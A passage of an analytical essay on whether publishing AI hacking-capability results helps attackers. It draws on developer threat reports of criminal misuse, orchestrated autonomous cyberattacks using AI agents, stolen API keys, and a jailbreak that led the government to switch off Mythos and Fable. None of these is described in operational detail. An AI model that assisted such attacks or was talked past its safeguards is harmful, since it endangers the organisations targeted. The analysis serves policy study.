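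The warning in this case came from a politician on television, and it stressed how easy the weapon was to use. A technical report that gave a model's score alongside the steps at which novices still failed might encourage attackers less. Withholding such reports also doesn't stop officials from making dramatic claims. On 11 June 2026, while CAISI's reports were halted, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours" (Blaze News, *Too hot to handle*, 2026).

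### How criminals choose a model

If capability results guide attackers, criminals will sometimes choose a model because of what they have read about it. There is little direct evidence of this. Developers publish accounts of how people misuse their models, but these are more useful for learning what criminals did than why they chose a particular model.

The closest case is a romance-scam bot that Anthropic (2025) described in its August threat report. The bot ran on Telegram and helped scammers write persuasive messages. It advertised Claude as a "high-EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence, according to BrainAI Pro's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025). The seller evidently thought that scammers cared which model they used. But a reputation for emotional intelligence comes from ordinary use and marketing, so withholding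 results about dangerous capabilities wouldn't have hidden it.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos, and it was illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers in order to copy it.

Anyone choosing a model purely by published hacking results would presumably have wanted Mythos. But Anthropic let only selected partners use it for part of that period, and switched both models off for over two weeks in June. The company also says safeguards greatly reduce the help these models give with harmful hacking. Criminals may have read the results and wanted Mythos but been unable to get it.

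In some cases, convenience probably mattered more to attackers than any ranking of models, because someone using a stolen access key is limited to the models it opens. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to target other organisations.

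The same attackers did read material that security researchers write. One appeared to collect submissions from HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies, to learn about particular targets. This supports the general worry that attackers study defenders' findings. But attackers can use a flaw report to break into a specific company, while they can use a capability score only to see which tool might help.

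Hackers may find a description of how to organise several AI agents more useful than a model's test score. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It found that orchestration, or how people arranged and directed the models, distinguished the most dangerous users from the rest better than technical skill did.

In November 2025 the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group ran largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026 it was seeing the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated. Critics of publication could suspect that the November report served as a template, and the timing is consistent with that. But attackers could also have discovered the approach independently, and free tools such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the same setup.

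A developer's threat report also gives incomplete evidence on this question, because the developer sees only the people who used its own models. For example, if someone compared five models and chose a competitor's over Claude, Anthropic's records would not show that choice.

Developers could look for clearer evidence in their own logs. For example, OpenAI could compare the number of dangerous chemistry requests to GPT-4o and o1 in the weeks before and after Bowen and colleagues published their table in early 2025. If requests rose sharply for GPT-4o but not for o1, some readers were probably using the table to choose a model, though many of the requests might have come from journalists and researchers checking the result.

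### The response to Mythos

The response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the most prominent recent case of defenders and governments acting on an AI model's hacking ability. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations controlled access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Blaze News.

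Governments acted over the following months. Hersman writes that Mythos's abilities spurred American national security officials to act and led to new directives and structures. She doesn't separate the effect of Anthropic's published results from the effect of using the model or hearing about it privately. The main events can be grouped roughly by the kind of information involved.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Information behind it |
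|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing | Its own tests; partners then get the model |
| By late June | A test with Mythos finds weaknesses in secure US government systems | Use of the model |
| 2 and 5 June | President Trump signs an order on AI and cybersecurity, then a national security memorandum | Unclear; officials had both public and private information |
| 12 June | The government forces Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable | By Anthropic's account, a narrow way round the safeguards |
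| 30 June | Anthropic restores access | An agreement with the government |

The most concrete defensive work came from access to the model. A bank can learn from a published score that AI has become good at finding flaws, but not which line of its own software is faulty. Glasswing's partners could have used the model to find such lines even if Anthropic had published nothing.

The test on government systems also depended on access. An unnamed official told AP that Mythos had identified weaknesses during a Glasswing exercise. Blaze News, which relays the story, adds that this doesn't mean anyone exploited them. Senator Warner went much further and claimed that the tool had broken into almost all classified systems. He attributed this to Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, and did not cite a published evaluation.

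The takedown on 12 June followed a finding of a safeguard failure, the third kind in the earlier table. Hersman reports that Anthropic disputed the decision and called the trigger a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets past safeguards only in limited circumstances. The government could act on such a finding without publishing it, but outsiders couldn't easily judge whether the failure justified switching off two models. Hersman writes that the government's use of its power seemed punitive and arbitrary.

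Publication matters most for people who have neither the model nor a confidential briefing. A hospital outside Glasswing couldn't scan its own software with Mythos, but the April announcement gave it a reason to do its next security upgrade sooner. Upgrading early is less precise than fixing a known flaw, but far more organisations can do it.

Published results can inform policy proposals, including Hersman's own. She cites a published test in which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and notes that it measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. She uses the result to argue that the United States should prepare for a biological equivalent of Mythos, and proposes a centre where government and AI companies would exchange classified information about threats, starting with biology. Her proposal is weaker evidence that publication helps defenders than a government decision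 or a repaired system would be.

Researchers could estimate the effect of publication alone by comparing Glasswing's partners with similar companies outside it. Both groups could read the announcement, but only the partners got the model. Suppose that before April both groups took 60 days to install urgent patches, and that afterwards the partners took 20 days and the others 45. Publication could explain at most the outsiders' 15-day improvement, while access to the model might explain the partners' further 25 days.

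The comparison would need care, because Anthropic probably invited companies with unusually good security teams, and those companies might have improved faster anyway. The outsiders would also have benefited from patches that the partners produced with Mythos, and would have had more patches to install.
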